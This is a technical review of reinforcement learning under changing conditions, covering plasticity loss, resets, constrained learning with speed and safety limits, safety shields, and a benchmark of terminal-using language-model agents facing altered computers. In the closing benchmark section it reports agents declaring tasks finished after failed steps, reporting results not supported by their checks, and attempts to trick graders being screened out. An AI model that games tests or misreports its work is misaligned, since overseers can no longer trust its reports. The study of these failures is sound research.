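For example, suppose an update moves μ by 0.1 and the sampled action was one standard deviation from μ. With σ = 1, the action's probability rises or falls by about 10 per cent. With σ = 0.1, it rises by 65 per cent if μ moved towards the action and falls by 78 per cent if μ moved away. A step that was safe early in training now far exceeds PPO's 20 per cent limit. That limit only removes the incentive to go further and can't undo a step that was too large.

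Grieco and colleagues also prove that the number of directions that become this steep is at most the number of joints times the number of samples in the batch. The other directions become flat by comparison, which would produce the loss of usable directions that Prakash and colleagues describe.

To check the growth rates on a simulated robot arm, researchers reset σ to its starting value every 500 training iterations. Gradients grew like σ^−1.24 and curvature like σ^−2.20, slightly faster than the minimum rates in the proofs. But the curvature at a given σ also grew about ninefold over the ten reset cycles, so something other than σ was also increasing it.

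On Slippery Ant, they recorded σ in 100 runs of each method. It collapsed along with the rewards in standard PPO and held up best under weight decay and continual backpropagation, the methods that kept working. Two further experiments controlled σ directly:

- **Smaller steps.** σ shrank as in standard PPO, but the learning rate fell in proportion to σ². The collapse disappeared, yet rewards stayed only slightly above 2,000.
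- **More noise.** Standard PPO ran with σ following the path it takes under weight decay. It then performed about as well as the agent with weight decay, although nothing restrained its weights.

The first experiment separates two effects of low noise, instability and limited exploration. Smaller steps remove the instability, but the ant still tries few new movements, like a bandit agent that has almost stopped trying its second option.

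The noise also complicates comparisons between methods, because an agent with less noise can score higher even if its average action is no better. When Grieco and colleagues removed the noise from the final policies, weight decay and PPO with the matched σ performed equally well. Continual backpropagation scored 20 per cent lower, which reverses the ranking that Dohare and colleagues reported.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ can fully explain why these remedies work. Their evidence supports this for weight decay on Slippery Ant, but not for loss of plasticity in general. Networks that classify images also lose plasticity, even though they have no action noise. The test of the final policies doesn't measure how quickly each agent adapted after a change.

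The robot arm gives more direct evidence about adaptation. After training a simulated seven-joint arm to reach target positions, the researchers locked its first joint and continued training for 500 iterations. Resetting σ once, to 1.0, worked much better than leaving it low, even when a bonus rewarded randomness. They then tested one policy per method on a real arm with 50 targets, where the maximum score was 0.1. The policy trained with the reset averaged 0.045, and the three others averaged between −0.013 and −0.009. The difference is clear for these four policies, but one training run per method is too few to tell much about how results vary between runs.

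### Sudden changes and slow drift

Chua and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in environments that drift. They changed the body mass of four simulated robots every ten episodes, with the values following a noisy wave, and compared methods that refresh a network with methods that protect what it has learned. One protective method penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. The other, synaptic consolidation, links each weight to a chain of slower copies that pull it back towards its older values.

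Both protective methods outperformed continual backpropagation and a reset of the network's last layer. Six or nine slow copies worked better than three. The other methods still did worse than the best version of consolidation when given larger networks, so consolidation's advantage didn't come simply from having more parameters. Chua and colleagues conclude that instability, not insufficient plasticity, causes most of the decline under gradual change. They acknowledge that they judged adaptation by performance and didn't measure plasticity directly.

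The two experiments differ in much more than the speed of change.

| | Slippery Ant | Drifting robots |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Floor friction | Body mass |
| Pattern | Jumps to an unrelated value every 2 million steps | Follows a noisy wave, with an adjustment every ten episodes |
| Do old conditions return? | Only by chance | Regularly |
| Algorithm | PPO, which learns from fresh experience | TD3, which also reuses stored experience |
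| Action noise | Learned, so it can collapse | Not learned |
| Runs per method | 100 | 5 |

The speed of change probably does matter. After a small change in mass, the old gait needs only a minor correction, so a reset throws away useful knowledge for little gain. After friction jumps from 1 to 0.05, much of the old gait may be useless, so the agent loses less by discarding it and needs more capacity to learn a new one. Old knowledge is also more useful if the same conditions will return, although consolidation still helped in Chua and colleagues' tests with drifts that didn't repeat regularly.

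The choice of algorithm could also explain the disagreement. TD3 has no learned σ, so it can't fail in the way Grieco and colleagues describe. Dohare and colleagues note that a large store of past experience can hide the effect of new data, which makes loss of plasticity matter less. Testing both kinds of change with the same robot and algorithm would separate these factors, but neither group did this.

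A network can lose plasticity even when its environment changes slowly. Dohare and colleagues trained very small networks on a prediction problem in which one input bit flipped at regular intervals. The error fell at first and then rose, in some networks to the level of a linear model. Together with PPO's collapse under constant friction, this suggests that gradual drift mainly affects how much an agent loses by resetting, not whether it can lose plasticity.

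### What resets cost

Resetting the whole network restores its ability to learn but erases its skills. An agent with a large store of experience can relearn them from the old data. PPO keeps little or no old data, so the ant would have to start again from nothing.

Replacing single units is gentler, but it can still destabilise training. The new unit adds nothing to the next layer at first, but the old unit's contribution vanishes at once. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, therefore move units only part of the way back to random starting values. At regular intervals, a unit's incoming weights become

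w ← (1 − r)·w + r·(new random weights),

and its outgoing weights shrink by the same fraction r. The method measures a unit's utility by the size of its gradients, relative to the average for its layer. Units at or below the average get the largest r. One that is 20 per cent above average gets only about 8 per cent of that maximum.

They tested this on a different implementation of Slippery Ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse when an agent's score fell at least 8,000 points below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least 4 million steps. No agent trained with partial resets collapsed in 15 runs, but every other method had some collapses. With a threshold of 4,000 points, plain Adam and every method that fully reset units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods had no collapses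 either, though agents that never reached a high score can't fall that far.

A full reset can also do more harm than good on other tasks. In a sequence of robot-arm tasks, the three full-reset methods finished with scores of 0.100 to 0.155, below plain Adam's 0.167, while partial resets finished at 0.200. In a sequence of simplified Atari games, partial resets finished at 52.3 and the next best method at 15.0, but there were only five runs and the scores varied widely.

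Another approach is to keep an untrained network from controlling the agent. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) alternates between two networks. The active one acts and learns, while the passive one learns from the same stored experience. At fixed intervals, the passive network takes over, and the one it replaces is reset to random weights and trains without acting until its next turn. With one training update per step, the networks swap every 100,000 steps.

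The table shows average scores over whole training runs on four simulated robot tasks. SAC is the underlying algorithm without resets. The ensemble resets one of several networks at a time but still lets recently reset networks influence actions.

| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Periodic full resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble with resets | 510 | 585 |
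| Alternating networks | 543 | 617 |

Alternating networks also avoided the sharp drops in performance that followed resets in the other two reset methods, but they require training a second network. Maheshwari and colleagues found nearly the same performance when they shrank both networks to have no more parameters combined than one SAC network, so the method can need little extra memory.

But these tasks did not change during training. If the friction under the ant changed, the shared store would still be full of experience from the old floor, and the passive network could take over with a gait that no longer worked.

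## Damaged robots that must obey a speed limit

The ant on the changing floor only had to earn reward. Many agents must also stay within a limit, and a change in the environment can make them exceed it while their reward stays high. The same actions may count more toward the limit, for example because a robot has lost a leg, or somebody may lower the limit. Most of the evidence is about the first kind of change.

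### Putting a price on a limit

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) for each action and a limit d on the total cost. The agent looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d,

where γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards and costs. For a speed limit, the cost might be 1 for every step above the limit and 0 otherwise. The constraint applies to an average. A policy that costs 3 in half of its runs and 9 in the other half meets a limit of 6, even though it exceeds 6 half of the time. A limit that must hold at every moment, such as the rule that a simulated firm's cash may not go below zero, needs a stricter form.

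The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, describe the usual version, in which the agent trains on r − λc instead of r. The multiplier λ is the price, in reward, of one unit of cost. After each episode the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(C − d)),

where C is the cost of the episode and α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. With unlimited data, this procedure leads to the best policy that meets the limit.

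For example, suppose an agent chooses a level x at which to drive a machine. Its reward is 10x − x²/2, and x may not exceed 6. The reward rises until x = 10, so the agent would choose 10 without the limit, and its best permitted choice is 6, which earns 42. With a penalty of λ per unit of x, the reward becomes 10x − x²/2 − λx, which is highest at x = 10 − λ, so a penalty of 4 makes the agent choose 6. In a problem like this, whenever the limit rules out the choice the agent would otherwise make, the best permitted choice is at the limit. Successful training therefore leaves no safety margin, and a small change is enough to cause a breach.

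If the limit falls to 4, the frozen policy still chooses 6 and exceeds the limit by 50%. It keeps earning 42, while a policy that obeyed the new limit would earn 32. As with the ban on heavy vans, the breach can't be detected from the reward. Relearning with the old penalty rate doesn't help either, because the penalised reward doesn't depend on the limit d and is still highest at x = 6. The penalty rate must be 6 to bring x down to 4.

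| Change | Frozen policy (x = 6) | After relearning at the old price of 4 | Right price and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit falls from 6 to 4 | Over by 2 | x = 6, over by 2 | Price 6, x = 4 |
| Limit rises from 6 to 8 | Under by 2 | x = 6, under by 2 | Price 2, x = 8 |
| Each unit of x costs 1.5, limit stays at 6 | Over by 3 | x = 4, on the limit | Price 4, x = 4 |

In the last row, the machine changes and the limit stays fixed. Relearning with the old penalty weight solves the problem completely only because of the numbers chosen; if each unit of x counted as 2 towards the limit, the right weight would be 3.5. But the frozen policy's penalised reward does fall, from 18 to 6, so an agent that is still learning has a reason to change its behaviour. When only the limit changes, the penalised reward stays the same.

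An agent that keeps updating its penalty λ will reach the new value it needs, but it must break the speed limit to get there. Each update raises λ by α times the excess over the limit, so for λ to rise from 4 to 6, the excesses minus any shortfalls must add up to 2/α. If the policy responds to each new λ immediately, the excesses with α = 0.5 are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4. With α = 0.1 they add up to 20. A larger α shortens the time over the limit, but if α is above 2, λ never settles.

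### Losing and regaining limbs

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, damaged and repaired simulated robots during training to see how learning agents cope when their bodies change but their speed limit doesn't. The first robot, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, starts intact, loses its back leg after a million steps, regains it after another million, and later loses its front leg, for eight phases in all. It earns reward mainly for forward speed, but each step above 3.2096 metres per second counts as one violation. The second robot is an ant that loses both front legs or both back legs and has a limit of 2.6222 metres per second.

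The third robot is an arm that turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. It spends two million steps on each task. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

The limits stayed fixed, and Coursey and colleagues assumed that the agents knew when each change occurred. The experiment therefore tests how agents handle changes in dynamics and tasks, but not changes in the limits or changes that agents must detect themselves.

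The paper compares ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, with seven other methods. Three come from safety research. CPO accepts only policy updates that it predicts will keep the average cost within the limit. PPO-Lag penalizes costs using a multiplier, and CPPO-PID also adjusts the multiplier according to how long the agent has been over the limit and whether the excess is growing. Two other methods try to prevent forgetting, one by mixing stored experience into each update and the other by elastic weight consolidation. The last two combine elastic weight consolidation with cost information.

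### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) counters catastrophic forgetting, here the loss of one gait while the robot learns another, by making important weights harder to change. At the end of each phase, it saves the weights θ* and estimates the importance F_i of each one. F_i is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the agent's actions with respect to that weight, so it is large if a small change in the weight would change what the agent does. In the next phase, the algorithm minimises

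L(θ) + Σ_i (k/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where L is the ordinary training loss and k sets the strength of the protection.

Suppose a weight was 0 in the old phase and the loss in the new one is (θ − 2)²/2. With the penalty, the minimum is at θ = 2/(1 + kF). The weight moves to about 1.8 if kF is 0.1, close to its new ideal value of 2, but only to 0.2 if kF is 9. Every phase adds another penalty, so the network gradually becomes harder to change, which can limit new learning much as loss of plasticity does.

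EWC protects any behaviour that earned reward, including speeding, so Coursey and colleagues tried two extensions. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, which is equivalent to fixing the multiplier at 5. Cost-Fisher EWC keeps the reward unchanged but divides each sample's contribution to F_i by 1 plus its cost, so that the weights responsible for unsafe actions can change more easily.

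The table shows final reward, total cost and forgetting, each averaged over five runs. Forgetting measures what share of the reward gained on a body is lost by the time that body returns.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cost | Forgetting | Ant: reward | Cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.242 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 0.022 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 0.588 | 2,709 | 886 | 0.303 |
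| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 0.284 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 0.001 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 0.242 | 2,689 | 801 | 0.013 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.242 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 0.008 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 667 | 0.173 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 0.180 | 2,690 | 312 | 0.051 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 0.221 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 0.006 |

On the cheetah, the three safe methods reduced speeding by about 90 per cent compared with PPO but earned about a quarter less reward. EWC alone kept PPO's reward and most of its speeding, and it forgot as much as PPO did. Experience replay had little speeding only because it never learned to run fast, and it ran out of memory on the other two robots.

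Safe EWC broke the speed limit least on both robots. Its lead is clear on the ant but unreliable on the cheetah, where its violations varied from run to run by more than their average. Its fixed penalty probably explains the result, because the agent gains from breaking the limit only if doing so adds more than 5 metres per second to the robot's speed. The penalty would stay the same if somebody lowered the limit.

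Cost-Fisher EWC barely reduced speeding by the cheetah and didn't reduce it for the ant. A step above the speed limit has a cost of 1, which only halves that sample's contribution to the importance estimate. The more basic problem is that leaving a weight free to change doesn't push it in the safe direction.

In another variant of Safe EWC, Coursey and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss, and costs rose to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. But the variant's reward, cost, forgetting and reported variation between runs are identical to those of PPO with EWC, so the penalty probably had no effect at all. The likely reason is that a recorded cost is a constant during an update, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the slope with respect to any weight and can't influence learning.

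### Does obeying the limit cause forgetting?

Coursey and colleagues conclude that satisfying constraints is fundamentally in tension with preventing forgetting. CPO is their clearest example, since it forgot far more than any other method on both robots. However, CPO uses a different base algorithm and learning rate from the rest, so the constraint may not be the cause. CPPO-PID, which is also constrained, forgot no more than PPO on the cheetah, and PPO-Lag, another constrained method, forgot the least on the ant. Most methods forgot little on the ant because the agents were still improving when an earlier body came back.

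The arm reveals a stronger conflict, between safety and getting the task done.

| Method | Success rate | Cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 | 0.440 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 0.560 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 55,758 | 0.025 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | −0.618 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 130,253 | 0.366 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 0.070 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 126,259 | 0.510 |

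The methods with low costs mostly failed at the tasks, so they had learned little that they could forget. Safe EWC subtracts 450 points of reward for each step that a mug lies on its side, which may have discouraged the arm from reaching past it. Costs also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation more than twice the average for PPO.

Violations rose for all the methods just after a change, even though the limit stayed the same. CPO's costs jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task came back, although CPO had already trained on it by then. Coursey and colleagues take this as evidence that CPO forgets the constraint. The first jump may not be forgetting, because CPO had learned movements that avoided the mug while turning off a tap, not a general rule about mugs. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting.

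*SafeAdapt* (2026) lists every state of the original task in which some actions are unsafe, along with the actions that are safe there. It then allows only updates that keep the policy choosing safe actions in all of those states, which guarantees safety on the original task however the policy changes elsewhere. The method needs a complete list of these states and correct labels for the actions, which would be hard to obtain for a running robot. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a body or task that the list didn't cover.

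### Frozen policies and new patients

A policy that can't keep learning must rely on its training or on outside protection. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested such policies on simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Patients differ in how they respond to insulin and absorb food, and the agent can't observe these differences. Each policy trained on one patient, then treated others with its parameters frozen.

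Seven of the eight safe learning algorithms kept the training patients in the target range 83 to 89 per cent of the time, but new patients only 74 to 78 per cent. For PPO-Lag, the drop from 85 to 75 per cent means about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. The eighth showed no drop because it performed badly on everyone, keeping patients in range less than 40 per cent of the time. Training on a single patient probably makes the gap larger than varied training would.

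Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a separate program that checks actions before the agent carries them out. The shield forecasts glucose for each of the most likely actions, using recent measurements to adapt its forecasts to the patient. It penalises an action if the forecast falls below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 above the real limit of 70. If there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the forecasts are no more than 10 too high, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that an approved action keeps glucose at or above 70. The margin restores some of the room for error that training for reward tends to remove.

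With the shield, PPO-Lag's time in range rose by 8 percentage points for type 1 diabetes, 14 points for type 2 with an insulin pump and 4 points for type 2 without one. In the last group, the shield also made glucose levels more variable. A shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again. A rule of thumb for safety can therefore depend on a patient's physiology as much as the policy it is meant to correct does.

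### Adapting the constraint to the conditions

A fixed limit can become unsafe even when the goal stays the same. A driver who wants to avoid collisions may need a longer gap in dense traffic than in light traffic. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* therefore adjusts thresholds for gaps and closing speeds to current and predicted traffic. In a simulated merging task, an unconstrained agent committed 165.1 violations on average and earned a reward of 177.6. Fixed constraints cut violations by 97 per cent, to 4.76, but lowered reward to 119.5. The adaptive method cut violations further, to 1.55, and lowered reward by another 8 per cent, to 109.7. Its detector reads the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test doesn't measure how well it would recognise a hidden change.

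In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), the agent infers the conditions from its first moments in each episode. A model forecasts how conditions will develop, and a filter accepts only manoeuvres that keep a safe distance under every plausible forecast. If no manoeuvre qualifies, the car brakes or takes another cautious action. Conditions had a 30 per cent chance of changing between episodes.

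| Protection | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Constraint based on forecast conditions | 2.03% |
| Forecast with an allowance for its error | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone did little better than reacting to current conditions. Allowing for errors in the forecast helped more, and this again provides a margin. These results come from only three runs per algorithm.

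Another approach spreads what remains of a total safety budget over the remaining steps. In Tomashevskiy (2026), *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, the basic limit for step t is

τ_t = (B − C_t) / (T − t),

where B is the budget, C_t the cost so far and T the length of the episode. With a budget of 6 and 100 steps, the first step may cost 0.06. If the agent has spent 4 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 2/50, or 0.04. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. An agent that always stays within these limits can't exceed the budget, but this requires an acceptable action at every step and correct estimates of what each action will cost.

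Across four driving tasks, this shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. Tomashevskiy compared it only with an unprotected agent, so the result doesn't show how much the adaptive limit improves on a fixed one. The formula would also respond immediately if someone cut the budget halfway through an episode, without relearning a penalty, but the experiments varied the traffic and not the budget.

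### When change outpaces the agent

An agent that could eventually adapt may still cause harm before it does. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes comparing the expected change in conditions with the largest change from which the agent can safely recover, and restricting the agent when the environment is likely to change more than that.

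A network first summarises recent events as a point in a space of possible conditions. A second network forecasts where that point will be a short time later, and the distance between the two points is the expected change A. To estimate the agent's capacity C, the method looks at past changes after which violations soon fell to an acceptable rate, and takes a cautious value from among their sizes. If A/C is greater than 1, the highest risk that an action may carry falls from its normal value τ₀ to

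τ₀ − b·(A/C − 1),

where b sets how strongly the method reacts. With τ₀ = 0.5, b = 0.2, A = 3 and C = 2, the threshold falls to 0.4. The method can use the same signal to filter actions, to penalise risky actions during learning, or both.

Tomashevskiy tested these versions on merging traffic and measured the share of steps with a violation.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000-step stretch |
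|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Learning penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Action filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The combined version did best soon after a switch, though its advantage over the filter alone is within the margin of error. The filter alone did better on the other two measures. The test can't separate early from late recovery because conditions switched with a probability of one half at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 switches.

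The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of measuring adjustment speed, because every protected version uses this signal and none uses an ordinary filter that ignores it. The study doesn't report how much the protection reduced task reward. The idea remains plausible, but a capacity measured early in training could be too high for a network that later loses plasticity. A forecast would also provide no warning of a sudden failure, such as the loss of a leg.

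### When the limit itself changes

All of these experiments changed bodies, patients, tasks or traffic but kept the same safety requirement. Fewer studies change the requirement, and their tests are mostly small simulations. There is therefore fairly broad evidence that changed dynamics can cause violations of a fixed limit, but the studies of changed limits mainly show that certain remedies can work.

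One remedy is to give the policy the limit as an input. In the machine example, the policy could learn the rule x = d and would move from 6 to 4 as soon as someone entered the new limit. It can't respond to a new limit that nobody enters. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that such a policy can handle limits that were not used in training, without being retrained.

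Such a policy may also have learned a rule that works only for the range of limits it was trained on. If the machine's limit rose to 12, the rule x = d would earn 48, less than the 50 available at x = 10. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar weakness in a policy that imitated recorded behaviour for a given limit. The policy adapted to some extent within the range of costs in its records, but above that range its cost rose sharply in one task and its reward fell substantially in others. The paper's own method, which receives targets for both reward and cost, followed the cost targets closely and stayed under the limit.

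A change can also affect which actions are penalized. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), two moving obstacles shrink the space in which a cart may balance a pole, and the method updates its estimate of the region from which the cart can still recover. Girstl and colleagues moved the penalized areas of a small maze after training. Their method learns where actions lead separately from the penalty for being in each place. For example, suppose one route spends four steps in area P and another spends five in area Q. If each step in P has a penalty of 1 and Q has none, the routes' total penalties are 4 and 0. If the penalties swap, the same step counts give 0 and 5, so the agent only has to relearn the penalties.

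The agent adapted quickly when the area where it incurred costs changed from a diamond to a larger square, even when it relearned only rewards and costs. Girstl and colleagues also tested adjusting the multiplier separately, since a new layout can require a different value. They judged the results mainly by the paths the agent took, because a new layout can change the task's difficulty, which makes rewards hard to compare.

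The hardest test reversed the map, so the agent had to cross the areas it had learned to avoid. It still found a way through, but obeying the old limit had kept it from gathering experience in those areas. Showing the network random observations from the whole maze beforehand helped. Without this preparation, retraining the full model sometimes made performance worse.

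## Terminal agents whose assumptions about the computer no longer hold

After losing a leg, a robot usually has to retrain before it can run well again. A language model that operates a computer may be able to adapt in context instead, and it may get an error message that describes the problem. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such agents adapt when something about the computer differs from what they expect.

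The agents work in a terminal, where they send text commands to a Linux computer and read the output. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment (the computer's files, programs and settings) and a grader (a set of automatic tests of the result). The instruction leaves out many details. For example, an agent asked to save a report in a folder will normally assume it can write to that folder, and in the original environment it can.

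### Breaking one assumption at a time

There are many ways to complete most terminal tasks, so an arbitrary change to the computer might affect none of the commands an agent uses. Other changes would make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues' method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), avoids both problems by starting from a strategy that worked. The language model GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

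1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes.
2. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts and the task's reference solution, then lists what they took for granted, such as a writable folder, an installed program or the way a tool behaves.
3. It proposes changes that would each make one assumption false, and writes an altered environment and an adapted solution for each. The goal and the standard of success stay the same, and the instruction doesn't mention the change.
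4. AGNI runs both solutions in the altered environment. It keeps the new task only if the original solution fails and the adapted one passes.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the new task eight times without knowing about the change. At least one attempt must pass, every passing attempt must respond properly to the change, and no attempt may try to trick the tests.

The changes can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the computer responds. The reward never changes, because the goal and the grader are fixed.

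In one task, the agent must pack two files, app.log and error.log, into an archive with no folder names in front of them, then extract error.log and record its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. The usual solution works only if tar, the archiving program, stores file names as given. In the altered environment, a setting called TAR_OPTIONS makes tar add "raw/" to the front of every name. The usual command still creates an archive, but the agent can't extract error.log because the file is now stored as raw/error.log.

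In two runs, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini got the message that error.log was not in the archive, listed the contents and saw the unexpected prefix. In one run, it suspected an inherited setting, rebuilt the archive with TAR_OPTIONS switched off, checked the names and passed all four tests. In the other, it repeated the archive command, saw the prefix again and stopped, failing three tests.

### How far success fell

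Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs of original and altered tasks: 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, a large set of automatically generated tasks, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from the harder Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted each version five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed before and after the change, with the relative drop in brackets.

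| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 (23%) | 93.2 → 71.7 (23%) | 88.8 → 79.7 (10%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 (34%) | 65.0 → 39.5 (39%) | 75.9 → 46.6 (39%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 (19%) | 83.6 → 58.3 (30%) | 73.8 → 61.4 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 (17%) | 70.2 → 49.3 (30%) | 66.0 → 54.0 (18%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 (63%) | 52.7 → 17.6 (67%) | 28.0 → 13.3 (53%) |
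| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 (51%) | 48.3 → 16.6 (66%) | 40.0 → 16.6 (59%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 (63%) | 32.4 → 10.3 (68%) | 21.1 → 6.9 (67%) |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 (37%) | 63.6 → 37.6 (41%) | 56.2 → 39.8 (29%) |

Every model scored lower on the altered tasks, but its original score did not reliably predict how much lower. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points below them on the altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B likewise went from ahead of Grok-4.20 to behind it.

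Singh and colleagues' main measure is the adaptation gap, the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the altered ones. This measure can make weak models look robust. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 had a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini (14.3 points versus 29.3) but lost a larger share of its successes (two thirds versus about two fifths).

AGNI derived the changes from GPT-5.5's habits, but they rarely missed other models' strategies. Depending on the model and the collection, 91 to 99 per cent of attempts at altered tasks used the part of the computer that had changed.

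More reasoning before each command often helped. On Endless Terminals, raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, while its score on the original tasks rose only from 85.4 to 94.5. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent on altered tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost about four points at high effort. The main comparison doesn't test the models on equal terms, because GPT-5.5 ran at high effort while Grok-4.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without reasoning.

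### Telling the agent what has changed

The change in an AGNI task is hidden. To find out how much this matters, Singh and colleagues repeated the Endless Terminals test with a short note added to the instruction. The note describes the change but not how to deal with it. For the archive task, it might state that TAR_OPTIONS adds "raw/" to file names, without telling the agent to switch the setting off.

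They then calculated the share of the gap that the note recovered:

recovery = (success with the note − success without it) / (success on the original task − success without the note).

For example, a model that falls from 80 to 50 per cent and reaches 71 per cent with the note has recovered 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70 per cent. On average, the seven models recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost points, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent. The rest of the gap probably remains because a problem can be hard to work around even when the agent knows what it is.

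The note helps agents notice the change, identifies its cause, and arrives before they have built anything on the false assumption. A large recovery therefore doesn't show that the agents had overlooked the evidence.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the transcripts and label each step to see where attempts went wrong. An agent recognises a change when it treats something as unexpected, and diagnoses it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response. The agent counts as having revised its strategy only if a new approach gets past the obstacle. The table compares two models on the altered Endless Terminals tasks.

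| Share of attempts | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the tests | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised problems equally often, but Grok-4.20's diagnosis rate was 25 points below its recognition rate, while GPT-5.5's was two points below. Singh and colleagues conclude that recognition alone doesn't explain the differences between models.

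However, failing to recognise the change seems to be the main remaining problem for GPT-5.5. It failed in 25.5 per cent of attempts and never recognised the change in 19.4 per cent. It had diagnosed the change in nearly all its successful attempts, so attempts without recognition probably make up about three quarters of its failures. They make up less than a third of Grok-4.20's failures.

Some changes produce no error unless the agent tests for one. One task was to build a web service on an altered computer, where a setting made the finished program crash on starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 confirmed that the program file existed but never launched it, and all ten tests failed. In another run, it launched the program, read the error, fixed the conflict and passed every test. This resembles the dormant faults in robots, except that the test needed here, launching the program, is ordinary good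 practice.

Even when an agent notices a suspicious result, it may not find the cause. In another task, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The altered computer stores the logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. GPT-5.5 noticed that the counts of zero were odd but repeated similar searches and reported that the words were absent. In one of its runs, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

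Agents that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat a step that had just failed. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed step at least once in 41 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, it retried again on the next step 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31 per cent of attempts.

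Every model succeeded more often when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis than when it revised without one. For Grok-4.20, the success rates were 64 per cent with a diagnosis and 20 per cent without. This may be partly because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix. The labels also depend on GPT-5.5, which judged its own attempts as well as the other models'. It was also given details of the change and whether each attempt had passed, although it was instructed not to infer the intermediate stages from this information.

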